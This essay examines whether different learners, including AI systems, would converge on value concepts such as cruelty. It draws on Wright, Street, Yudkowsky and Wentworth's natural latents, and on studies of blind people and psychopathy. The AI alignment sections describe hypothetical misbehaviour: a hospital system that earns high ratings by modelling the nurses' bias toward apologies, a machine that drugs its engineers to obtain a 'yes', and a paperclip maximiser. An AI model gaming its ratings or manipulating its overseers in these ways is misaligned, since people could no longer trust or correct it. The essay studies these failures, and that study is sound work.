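Wright's other tests concern disagreement and explanation. Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, compares judging to taking photographs. If two photographs show the same scene in incompatible ways, one of the cameras was faulty or misused. So if moral judgements represent facts in a serious sense, every moral disagreement must involve a fault such as ignorance, confusion or prejudice, unless it is due to vagueness. Wright calls this requirement cognitive command. Humour seems to fail it. Two friends can hear every word of a comedian's act, and one can laugh while the other is bored, without either making a mistake.

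He uses the example of a frozen pond to test how much a supposed fact explains besides beliefs about it. The ice explains why someone believes that the pond is frozen. It also explains things that don't depend on anyone's beliefs about ice, such as why the goldfish gather near the bottom, why a person who steps on the surface slips, and why a thermometer placed on it reads zero. An obligation, by contrast, seems to affect nothing until someone recognises it.

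| Concept | Do judgements track or determine the facts? | Must disagreement involve a fault? | Do the facts explain much besides judgements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Track | Yes | Yes: a square peg jams in a round hole |
| Colour | Determine, according to Wright | Yes, in clear cases | Yes: it helps explain how insects behave |
| Humour | Probably determine | Probably not | Very little besides people's reactions |
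| Cruelty | Neither answer fits well | Disputed | Disputed |

The same concept can pass one test and fail another. Wright (2022), in *Deflating inflationism?*, notes that colour may depend on our judgements and still explain a good deal in botany and the study of animals. So if two learners agree about colour, they may have found something that matters to bees as well as to people, even if human judgement settles where red ends and orange begins.

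### Why cruelty is hard to place

Wright's own moral example, which is close to cruelty, is whether a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. A good judge would have to consider Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, and make no errors of fact or logic. She would also have to be morally suitable, with the right principles or sentiments. But that condition assumes moral facts, so her judgement can't be what determines them. Wright concludes that moral qualities are not like colours. He also thinks they are unlike shapes, because they interact with the rest of the world in fewer ways and he sees no plausible account of how we could detect them.

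Suppose two people know everything about how a parrot lives alone in its cage, but only one of them thinks that keeping it there is cruel. Wright doubts that disputes over the moral status of animals, or over mercy-killing, always involve a cognitive fault. But someone who says that burning a cat for fun isn't cruel has probably misunderstood the word or failed to notice the suffering. Testing whether disagreement involves a cognitive fault may therefore give different answers for central and disputed cases of cruelty.

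It may also be impossible to apply the test neutrally. Wright (1998), in *Comrades against Quietism*, quotes Simon Blackburn's doubt that we can tell whether a moral disagreement shows a cognitive defect without relying on the considerations that suggest expressivism, the view that moral statements express attitudes. Someone who already thinks the two people merely have different attitudes to parrots will see no defect, while a convinced realist will see one.

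Cruelty does better than obligation on the pond test. A cruelly treated dog may cower when a stranger raises a hand, even if nobody has ever judged the treatment cruel. A critic can say that pain and fear explain the cowering, and that calling the treatment cruel adds nothing to the explanation. A naturalist like Boyd would reply that a kind can explain things through its parts, as a disease explains a death through damage to particular organs. This reply works only if cruel acts have something in common, so anyone who accepts shapelessness can't use it.

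Even if cruelty failed every test, judgements about it could still be true. Wright suggests that a moral claim might be true if people can justify it and the justification would survive any amount of further information and reflection. People could then agree because they had all refined their moral sense by its own standards. Such agreement would be worth having, but it wouldn't be evidence of a fact that learners with other standards would also find. In the 3:16 interview *Truth, Objectivity, Meaning and Realism*, Wright adds that a subject is objective if its best methods allow only one answer to each question, as in simple arithmetic. Whether those answers describe something independent of us is a separate question.

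### Evolution as a shared cause

People in very different societies agree that they have special duties to their own children and that they should return favours. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, offers an explanation of this agreement that doesn't mention moral truth. Ancestors who felt drawn to protect their young and help those who helped them left more descendants. These feelings existed long before anyone could put them into words, and they still influence the judgements people reach by reflection.

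Street thinks that our considered moral judgements would have been very different if we had evolved like lions or social insects. Male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and the cubs' mothers mate with those males soon afterwards. Social insects devote themselves to the colony and hardly protect themselves as individuals.

Her argument is a dilemma for realists about value:

1. Suppose that evolution had nothing to do with the truths about value that realists believe in. Then relying on our moral judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. We might arrive, but only by luck. Reflection doesn't help, because it consists of testing some of our evaluations against others, and evolution has influenced all of them.
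2. Suppose instead that evolution favoured people who could recognise these truths. Then the realist has made a scientific claim, and Street thinks there is a better one. Parents who judged that they should care for their children cared for them, and more of their children survived. It makes no difference to this explanation whether the judgement was true.

Street's explanation also covers cases that the realist's does not. People tend to favour members of their own group over outsiders, and many of us now think this is a mistake. Street can explain the tendency, because helping relatives and likely allies would have been useful whether or not it was justified. The realist can hardly explain it by saying that we evolved to recognise the truth that outsiders matter less.

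*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) illustrates this kind of argument with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. If the same person had given the pill to a million people, they would all agree with you, but their agreement would add no evidence that the belief is true.

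### Realist replies to Street

Some realists defend the claim that evolution favoured moral knowledge. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) argues that the three main objections to this claim are flawed. Naturalists can defend the claim most easily. If goodness consists partly in what holds a group together, our ancestors had as much reason to notice it as to notice fires and cliffs. Street replies that we would still need to know that goodness is that natural property and not another, and that evolution has influenced our opinions about that as well.

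In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) considers whether a claim such as "pain is usually bad" is true. If it is, evolution could have led us towards moral truth without our ancestors having to detect any, since creatures tend to find harmful things painful and to judge them bad. If it is false, many of our moral judgements are wrong anyway, and realists should admit it. Skarsaune concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries about moral knowledge that realists already had.

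*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common response, which is that the argument proves too much. If it refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. But it seems absurd that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes.

The last two replies may show that realists can keep their moral beliefs, but they don't make human agreement evidence for those beliefs, because people who share an evolutionary history are not independent witnesses. Only a successful defence of tracking would do that. Response-dependent theories avoid the dilemma, because if our attitudes help determine what is good, we should expect the two to match. But on such theories, a species with a different history could have different values without being mistaken.

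### Three explanations for two learners agreeing

Suppose two pupils give the same answers in an arithmetic test. Both may have worked the answers out, both may have memorised them from the same textbook, or one may have copied from the other. More generally, when two learners agree and chance is not the reason, there are three basic explanations:

- Both track the same feature of the world.
- The same source shaped both.
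- One has modelled the other.

Shared mistakes can be a sign that judges did not reach their answers independently. Suppose two pupils take a test of 100 questions with five options each, and each gets 90 right. If they work independently and every wrong option is equally tempting, they should both go wrong on about one question, and pick the same wrong option a quarter of the time, which gives about one shared wrong answer in every four tests. Six in a single test would suggest a common source or copying, but wouldn't prove it, because a badly worded question can mislead two honest pupils in the same way. The human tendency to favour one's own group, if it is a mistake, is a shared mistake of this kind.

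A teacher who can change the circumstances learns more:

| What the teacher does | Both work it out | Both memorised one textbook | One copies the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the numbers in a question | Both give the new right answer | Both give the old answer | Both give whatever the first pupil gives |
| Has one pupil study from a book with different answers | They still agree | They disagree | They still agree |
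| Puts them in separate rooms | They still agree | They still agree | They probably disagree |

All three changes have counterparts for learners that judge acts to be cruel. Changing the numbers corresponds to changing the act, as in Williams's example of the die. Changing the book corresponds to giving one learner a different history or different training data. Using separate rooms corresponds to removing every trace of one learner's judgements from what the other learns from. We can't change human evolutionary history, so Street's comparisons with other species have to serve as a rough substitute.

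The explanations can also combine. Two language models that agree about cruelty have usually both learned from human writing, so they share a source. Much of what they learned is how people judge, so each has also modelled people. An anthropologist who agrees with the villagers has modelled them, but she has also watched how they behave, and may notice that someone broke the village's rules before any villager does.

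Response-dependence makes the distinction harder to draw. If people's actual reactions determine what is cruel, a learner that models those reactions is tracking cruelty, and the first and third explanations are both true. If a learner changed its verdicts after a drug like the one in the nurse example dulled everyone's reactions, that would show it was following the reactions and not just the acts. Whether it was still following cruelty would depend on which theory of cruelty is correct, and no observation of the learner could settle that.

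### From similar models to a single reality

In a July 2026 paper, Landau and Keren ask what explains the agreement between neural networks, and distinguish two readings of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The stronger reading is that networks gradually uncover the structure of reality, much as some philosophers of science think successful theories do. The weaker reading is that networks build similar statistical models of whatever produced their data. They argue that the measured similarities support only the weaker reading, since networks trained on large datasets might develop similar useful structures without converging on reality itself.

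The difference matters more for values than for dogs, because writers decided which cruel acts to mention and what to call them. Even if two networks modeled the writers' sentences equally well and agreed closely, we wouldn't know how much of the agreement came from the acts and how much from the writers.

Landau and Keren propose looking at how the system uses a state. Their proposal draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who thinks that an internal state can come to represent something through learning if it reliably helps the system succeed at a task. Suppose one network learns to predict which remarks readers will call cruel, and another learns to predict which remarks will make the person addressed leave the room. Their internal states might score as similar on a similarity measure, because the same remarks often do both. But the first network succeeds by predicting readers' verdicts,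 while the second succeeds by predicting how the person addressed will react. The difference would show up with a remark that makes someone leave the room although no reader finds it cruel.

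## What a system must model in order to learn human values

AI safety researchers came to the problem of value concepts by asking how to give a powerful machine a goal such as preventing cruelty. One obvious plan is to show the machine many cruel acts and many harmless ones, and let it work out the difference. Whether the plan can succeed depends on what the machine would have to know, besides these examples, to sort new acts as we would.

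### Poisons and unnatural categories

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, used the concept of poison to explore this problem. Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom are poisons, while carrots, water and oxygen are not. It would be very hard to work this out by looking at the substances, because poisons share an effect on the human body. Yudkowsky's definition has the same form as the response schema: a substance is a fatal poison if and only if giving it to a human causes the human to die. A ton of carrots dropped on someone's head is also fatal, so the definition has to specify a small dose, given gently.

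Whether a substance is a poison depends on how it affects people, but a learner can apply the concept without knowing what anyone thinks or feels. It only has to find out whether the person who took the substance died, and living people differ from dead ones in so many ways that almost any learner would notice.

Yudkowsky then imagines two more poisons. One destroys a kidney, and we would call it dangerous but not fatal, since people can live with one kidney. The other destroys most of the brain but leaves enough for the body to keep breathing, and he expects us to call it fatal. Both poisons ruin an organ and leave a breathing body, and he thinks we classify them differently because we care much more about brains than about kidneys. Some patients' brains are badly damaged but not destroyed. Whether a poison has killed such a patient is a moral question, and no experiment will answer it unless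 we first agree on which facts matter.

He called a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it. "True happiness" is another of his examples. A woman with an electrode permanently stimulating the pleasure centre of her brain is in a state that resembles happiness, and whether we call it true happiness depends largely on whether we think it is worth having.

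The example of the two organs is less clean than it seems, because a learner that only had to predict what patients will do next would also separate the two poisons. Someone who loses most of her brain stops talking, working and recognising her children, while someone who loses a kidney mostly carries on as before. But such a learner would have less reason to put the boundary exactly where we do. During thirty years of unconsciousness, a patient who will eventually wake behaves much like one who never will, but the difference is enormous to the patient's family.

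Yudkowsky's last example shows why the exact boundary might matter. Engineers who want paperclips for their own sake want a machine to make them. They show it paperclips along with near misses such as staples, and it learns to sort new objects as they do. Later, when it is much more powerful, it fills the universe with molecule-sized paperclip shapes. The engineers had never considered such objects, but if they had, they would have decided that these were not real paperclips. In an office, we could test a doubtful paperclip by trying it on some paper. No such test works when a concept describes what someone wants for its own sake, because only that person's judgement could settle the doubtful cases.

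The machine could ask the engineers, but it would need the right concept of asking. If it counted any "yes" as an answer, it could get one by drugging them. The same difficulty arose with informed responses in the example of the nurse.

### Reflective concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, guessed that most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky came from one belief, the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is roughly the claim that different minds studying the same world will mostly arrive at the same concepts. Yudkowsky had written that an AI would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth thought there was a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was right about this disagreement. He thought that in the extreme version of Yudkowsky's view, nobody could give a machine a human goal, because the machine would have no concepts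 that could express it.

Yudkowsky's reply was milder than the passage Wentworth had quoted. He said it wouldn't surprise him to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected less overlap with human concepts about actions, and the least with what he called reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on what goes on inside the mind that uses them. His example was "easy to understand", since a page of algebra is easy or hard only for a particular reader. An AI that has nothing like our sense of effort might not have this concept at all. It might instead have seven concepts, each for how well a different kind of method works on a problem. He described both human values and corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as "heavily reflective concepts".

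A reply in the discussion listed "appealing" as a reflective concept and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective ones. Marriage fits the second group even though a priest and a judge can disagree about whether a couple were ever married, because each of them is applying rules that an outsider could look up. There are no such rules for whether a melody is appealing.

Reflective concepts are close to response-dependent ones, but the responses that count are those of the mind using the concept. A Martian who uses "appealing" as we do calls a melody appealing when it appeals to her, but if she says that it appeals to humans, she is stating a fact about humans that she can check by watching them. One participant in the discussion objected to Yudkowsky on these grounds, arguing that an observer could study an alien species and learn to predict what it values and what it finds easy to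 understand without consulting the observer's own reactions. Another participant answered that many human values are about people's inner states, such as being happy or in pain, unlike the goal of a robot that only wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world. That is true, but it doesn't meet the objection, because an outsider can study human pain too.

Wentworth replied to Yudkowsky about a year and a half later, agreeing that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as people do. He wasn't confident, but he thought even a very different mind might want the concept "easy for a human to understand" for predicting humans. He thought the same could hold for many other reflective concepts. If so, researchers could use such a concept in an AI, as long as they didn't expect the AI to "magically care about" it.

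Yudkowsky and Wentworth may disagree less on this point than it seems. Yudkowsky's claim is mainly about the concepts an AI would use to think about its own affairs, while Wentworth's reply is about the concepts it would use to predict human affairs. An AI could have an accurate concept of what humans find cruel without using any concept of cruelty in thinking about its own affairs.

### What makes an abstraction natural

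Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* describes an abstraction as a summary of the information about a thing that is relevant to other things far away from it. The height of a tree matters to someone on the other side of a field, but the exact position of each of its molecules makes no practical difference, because the movement of the air in between wipes out any trace of it. An abstraction is natural if the summary stays much the same whatever we count as far away. According to *A Test Suite for Concepts*, concepts also save memory. A learner that has the concept "tree" stores a compact description instead of a list of every tree it has seen, and it can still predict what a new tree will be like.

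Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a loaded die. Suppose someone rolls the die 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 results, X₂ the other 500, and Λ the bias. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that once we know Λ, neither half of the results tells us anything more about the other:

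P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second, redundancy, is that we can work out Λ from either half alone, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The die meets both conditions, at least approximately. Once we know how strongly it favours sixes, the first 500 rolls don't help us predict the rest. Either half of the rolls also gives nearly the same estimate of the bias. With only two rolls, redundancy would fail, because we can't estimate the bias well from a single roll. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is another natural latent. Any sizeable portion of the gas gives the same reading, and once we know the temperature, the motions of the molecules at one end barely help us predict those at the other.

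A theorem about translation motivates these two conditions. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable that satisfies mediation, but their variables may be very different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever one he chose, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

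The proof in outline is as follows. Suppose that Alice's variable is natural. Bob's variable accounts for the whole connection between the two halves, so it must contain anything they have in common. That includes Alice's variable, since each half reveals it. Now suppose only that Alice has her guarantee. Bob may use X₁ itself as his variable, or X₂, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her variable can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, as redundancy requires.

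So a version of the convergence argument has been proved for natural latents. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the same observations, so it doesn't apply to a learner that has never encountered those observations. It also doesn't guarantee that Bob has Alice's concept in a usable form. If his variable records every molecule, it determines the temperature, but he may never calculate it. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds with limited capacity to settle on natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that keeps all the information one part of the world carries about another. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, not a result.

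Some collections have no natural latent. In the discussion of an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, one participant says that a good method for finding abstractions should find "tree" when given 1,000 trees, but nothing when given a mixture of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. If cruel acts are shapeless, they may look like such a mixture to a learner that ignores how people react to them.

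### "Tree" and "cruel" in data with and without people

A learner that has never seen a human being could find the concepts "oak" and "tree" from cameras on an uninhabited island. If X₁ is the leaves of a tree and X₂ its bark, "oak" approximately satisfies the conditions. A botanist can recognise an oak from a leaf or from a piece of bark, and once we know that the tree is an oak, the outline of one leaf does little to help predict the pattern of cracks in the trunk. The fit is only approximate because an old or sick tree may show its age or illness in both places. "Tree" alone doesn't satisfy mediation here, because an oak's leaves help to predict its bark even when we already know that it is a tree. The general concept "tree" appears when X₁ and X₂ are instead two large random samples of trees of every kind, since both samples give nearly the same picture of what trees are like.

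The same cameras record a cat that catches a mouse, lets it go and catches it again. Let X₁ be what the cat does and X₂ how the mouse behaves for the rest of the day. The two are connected roughly by how badly the cat has hurt and frightened the mouse, which a learner could estimate from either. So the learner has a reason to represent harm. It could also find finer distinctions, such as between harm from an animal and harm from a falling branch, since a mouse can learn to avoid cats. But nothing that happens later on the island depends on whether the cat's game was cruel, as opposed to painful and frightening, so the learner has no reason to represent that distinction.

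Suppose now that the data also contain people's reactions. Two groups of 100 people from the same society read about an act, and each person says whether it was cruel. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two sets of answers, and Λ the society's view of the act. Suppose also that half the acts count as cruel in this society, that each person gives the society's verdict 80% of the time, and that people make their mistakes independently. Mediation holds because, once we know the society's view, knowing one group's answers doesn't help us predict the other's. Redundancy depends on the size of the groups. Before anyone answers, there is one bit of uncertainty about the society's view. One person's answer leaves 0.72 bits, while the answers of 100 people leave almost none. The society's view is therefore a natural latent over large groups of its members, and representing it would help a learner that has to predict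 those groups' answers.

Redundancy can fail when societies disagree. If the first group comes from a village where many people keep caged parrots and the second from a village where nobody does, they may give opposite verdicts on the cages. We could restore redundancy by putting people from both villages in each group. The natural latent would then be a statistic, for example that 60% of people condemn the cages.

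In the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Math*, someone asked a similar question about how an average difference between men and women could be a natural latent when you can't see it in any single pair of people. The answer was that the average in a large sample barely changes when any one person is left out, which is enough for the weaker form of redundancy the post uses. Averages like this are natural latents, and very different learners might well agree on them. But as with the nurse, a count of reactions doesn't by itself determine whether the cages are cruel.

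### The things people value and their values

*Alignment By Default* led many readers to think that Wentworth considered human values a natural abstraction. He has since distinguished values from their inputs, the things that people care about. He is fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He said he was agnostic about values themselves, mainly because they vary more between cultures than judgements about what counts as a tree. He later described the essay's 70% estimate as being about the inputs and raised it to at least 85%, although the essay applies the figure to human values.

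Given this distinction, the essay supports much less than it seemed to. Suppose two neighbours are arguing about whether to cut down an old oak. Both have the concepts of an oak, shade, and a child who might fall from a branch. They may agree on how likely a fall is and how much shade the tree gives, and still disagree about what to do. A learner that shares all their concepts and information could side with either of them. Having the concepts still helps the learner, because without the concept of a child it couldn't understand what worries the neighbour who wants the tree cut down.

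Another writer distinguishes two things people might mean when they call human values a natural abstraction, and compares them to two shapes. Most civilisations would have the concept of a sphere. Hardly any would think of the exact shape of the human body on their own, but aliens who dealt with us would soon need a concept of it. The writer thinks human values are probably like the body rather than the sphere. If so, a learner will acquire a concept of them, but only by encountering people.

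### Predicting people

This suggests the main reply to the objection to step 4. Advanced AI systems will encounter people, or at least a great deal of human writing, and a system that must predict what people say and do will predict better if it models what they value. Suppose it has to continue a story in which a woman has just found out that her brother hurt the dog on purpose. The concept of cruelty will help it predict whether she shouts at him, what she tells their mother, and why he lies about it.

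One participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that people pursue goals consistently enough that treating them as having goals makes them easier to predict, so an efficient model of anything that depends heavily on human behaviour should contain human values in some fairly explicit form. The participant also expects, with less confidence, that such a model would include how people's values would change with further thought, since we can often guess what a young cousin will care about when she is older.

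Someone objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they say they value. The reply was that modeling both helps to predict behavior, because people's beliefs about their own values also affect how they act. It may even help to model the conclusions people are struggling to reach, just as it is easier to predict students' mistakes on a math problem if one knows the right answer. If so, a system that learns to predict people could gain some grasp of their informed responses as well as their actual ones. But the comparison assumes that there is a right answer, or at least a limited range of valid ones. Another critic doubts that there is one for values, and says that neither what people want now nor what they would want after reflection extends reliably to circumstances very unlike our own.

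The reply is convincing for familiar cases. It is also a good argument against the idea that an AI's concepts would be entirely alien. As a further comment in the discussion points out, a machine that shared none of our concepts couldn't learn about electrons from our physics books, because it couldn't read them.

But anyone who gives this reply accepts the objection's second premise, that a learner has to model the people whose responses settle the cases, and adds that AI systems will do so. An AI would then have a concept of cruelty because it had studied humans. The convergence argument's conclusion that learners will share values may still be true for systems that learn from people, but it no longer follows from the structure of a world that all learners study.

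A comment on *Alignment By Default* reaches much the same conclusion about "human values" in the ordinary sense. The commenter says that learning this sense doesn't require the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a system whose data include human language will learn what people mean by the phrase as it learns any other. But what people mean by it is full of contradictions. The commenter expects that a system maximising "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the phrase would produce many displays of virtue and little improvement in the world. "Human values" could instead mean the values an ideal philosopher would reach after very long reflection, but the commenter doubts that anyone could recognise those from ten examples.

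### Eight kinds of act

Even if a system has all the right concepts, people still have to tell it something about which acts are good. Suppose that acts differ only in whether they cause pain, whether they are done in secret, and whether they break a promise. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of act. Each kind can be labelled good or bad, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings for the system to choose from.

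Two learners can describe every act identically in terms of the eight kinds, and represent the three features identically, yet one may label an act bad exactly when the other labels it good. If any of the 256 labellings could be right, a person would have to label all eight kinds, because the label of one kind gives no information about the label of another.

Now suppose that the right labelling follows a single feature. Acts might be bad when they cause pain, or bad when they don't. With three features and two directions, only six labellings remain. Three questions are enough to identify the right one:

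| Bad acts are those that | An act with all three features | An act that only causes pain | An act that is only secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| cause pain | bad | bad | good |
| are secret | bad | good | bad |
| break a promise | bad | good | good |
| don't cause pain | good | good | bad |
| aren't secret | good | bad | good |
| don't break a promise | good | bad | bad |

Every row has a different pattern of answers, so the three answers pick out one row. Two answers would not always be enough, because they allow only four patterns. With no answers, the learner can't choose between "bad acts cause pain" and its opposite, because the two are equally simple and use the same concept.

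The reduction in the number of answers needed grows quickly with the number of features. With twenty features there are more than a million kinds of act, but only forty labellings follow a single feature, and six well-chosen answers are enough to identify the right one.

According to a review of *Alignment By Default*, a system can make many observations of the world but gets labels from people only now and then. It needs fewer labels if what it has learned from the observations makes them easier to describe, but natural abstractions "cannot lower" the amount of labelled data "to zero". A further comment on the essay gives an example from human communication. If someone who doesn't speak your language points at two power outlets in turn, you will assume they mean power outlets, not places one shouldn't touch with a screwdriver, although both descriptions fit.

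The right labelling may not be on the learner's short list. Suppose people think an act is bad only when it causes pain and breaks a promise. They will answer the three questions in the table with bad, good and good, and the learner will conclude that bad acts are those that break a promise. It will be wrong about two of the eight kinds, the painless acts that break a promise, and it will have no way to detect the error from those answers. So the amount of human data that shared concepts save depends on how closely people's values follow those concepts, which Wentworth was unsure about. If value concepts were shapeless with respect to the three features, the learner would again have to ask about all eight kinds.

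### Representing a value and pursuing it

An AI might predict people's values very well while pursuing something else or, if it only makes predictions, pursuing nothing that we would call a goal. Similarly, a swindler who telephones pensioners has to know what they care about, but he uses that knowledge to rob them. He knows, for example, that a grandmother who loves her grandson will probably send money at once if she believes he is in jail. Someone in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* gives the example of an actor who plays a murderer convincingly without feeling any urge to kill.

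The participant who expects predictors to represent human values sees little reason why, by default, those representations would relate to the AI's own values in a way we would like. Researchers could still use the representations as a starting point if they could locate them inside a system, perhaps with fitted readouts, and had a separate method of giving an AI a goal.

*Alignment By Default* describes one way in which ordinary training might lead a system to use a concept of human values that it has already learned. Suppose a hospital has a system that has learned a good deal about people, including what kindness is. The hospital trains it to answer patients' questions, and nurses rate each answer for kindness. The nurses usually judge well, but they give high marks to any answer that contains an apology. The system can earn good ratings by using its concept of kindness or by modelling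 how the nurses rate. If there are only a few ratings and they contain a lot of random error, the concept of kindness is easier to use, because the system already has it and it fits the ratings well enough. If there are many ratings, the system can detect the effect of apologies and will score better by modelling the nurses.

Wentworth thinks the ratings would have to be good enough to point to the right concept but too poor to reveal how people produced them, and he admits that there may be no such middle range. Assuming that a system does have a simple representation of human values, he gave a 10–20% chance that training would lead it to use that representation correctly. He thought the most likely failure was that training would shape the system to look as if it was doing what people wanted. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term.

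In the hospital, a system that aims at kindness and one that aims at high ratings may both have an accurate concept of kindness, and they will give similar answers to most patients. They differ when an apology would please a nurse but do nothing for the patient. The nurses' ratings can't reveal this difference because the nurses rate such apologies highly.

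## Experiments on people and vision models that predict responses they do not have

A hospital system could predict which answers patients will find kind without feeling anything for them. Some people are in a similar position. People born blind have never seen red, and people with psychopathy seem to feel much less than others do when someone suffers. Researchers can compare their judgements with other people's to test how much of a response-dependent concept someone can learn without the usual response. They use similar tests on vision networks to study how much of the concept is available to a machine that has learned only to process pictures.

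### What people born blind know about colour

Locke thought that a blind person could learn to say "marigolds are yellow" while believing that yellow was a texture. Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has tested what blind people know about how things look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers counted how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' counts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups sorted in the same pattern, and 0 that their patterns were unrelated.

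The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans as white animals, and pigs and flamingos as pink ones, but the blind participants formed no such groups.

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. For example, blind participants gave bats the skin of mammals and the shape of birds. This works badly for colour, because animals of the same kind, such as polar bears and grizzly bears, can differ in colour. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words.

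Blind people do better on questions about how colour works. In a later study by the same group, participants judged how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. The National Eye Institute (2021) reported that, like sighted people, the blind participants understood that two bananas are probably the same colour, and why. Barratt, summarising the study for the British Psychological Society, wrote that they also made much the same inferences as sighted people about objects they had never heard of. Yet only half of the blind participants in the group's work said that bananas are yellow, while all the sighted participants did.

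Hauptman, Keil and colleagues looked more closely at how such inferences work in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours 60 manufactured objects have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps only one object do its job. Individual blind participants' guesses correlated 0.59 on average with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both blind and sighted participants guessed more colours for the objects that benefit from them. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention".

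Hauptman and colleagues put the same questions to a version of the language model GPT-4 trained only on text. It began the explanation of its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen". Its guesses correlated about 0.5 with those of either group. The researchers also measured how many more colours each group gave to one object in a pair than to the other. On this measure GPT-4 agreed fairly well with the blind participants (0.60), but its agreement with the sighted participants was too weak to distinguish from chance (0.23). So a learner without sight can get a good deal of this knowledge from language, though perhaps not all of it, and not always in the same way.

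People also learn looser associations through language. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early in life think of red as heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. However, people can know a fact about colour without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an older experiment in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting the same items into groups.

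These studies support one half of the objection to step 4 and limit the other. They show that a learner can understand a lot about the responses without having them. They don't show that anyone could learn about colour without the responders, because the blind participants had lived among sighted people and spoken their language all their lives. Blind people also can't apply the concept to a new object by themselves. *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of a blind man who wants his shirt to match his trousers. He knows that red is closer to orange than to green, but he has to ask someone which shirt is red. He could use a colour detector instead, but only if its makers had set it to agree with sighted people.

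### Psychopathy and moral judgement

A person who feels little sympathy can still see someone kick a dog and hear the dog yelp. In this respect, a person with psychopathy is better placed to apply "cruel" than a blind person is to apply "red". The question is whether weak emotional responses make it harder to tell which acts are wrong, or in what way they are wrong.

*Psychopaths and blame* describes the usual test, the moral/conventional task. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that pulling someone's hair would still be wrong. In a small early study by the psychologist James Blair, people with psychopathy tended not to make this distinction. They said nearly everything was wrong, whatever the authorities allowed. A common explanation was that they lacked empathy, and so didn't see a victim's suffering as a reason against an act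 that holds even when an authority allows it.

But prisoners may also condemn everything to make a good impression. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, made this harder by using a version of the task that forced participants to choose between the two categories. They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did on the task. Some individual components of psychopathy did, and so did factors unrelated to it, such as IQ. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy cannot know what is morally wrong.

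A total psychopathy score can hide effects that cancel out. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a 2021 study of criminal offenders, again found no meaningful relation between total scores and moral decisions, but different components of psychopathy predicted opposing decisions. So the 2012 result counts against the claim that psychopathy as a whole destroys the ability to draw the distinction, but it doesn't show that emotion plays no part in drawing it.

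Other studies separate what people judge from what they would do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) gave 102 students ten moral dilemmas and asked whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would harm one person for the greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable. A person can also know what others condemn without condemning it. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study that asked some participants whether they found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

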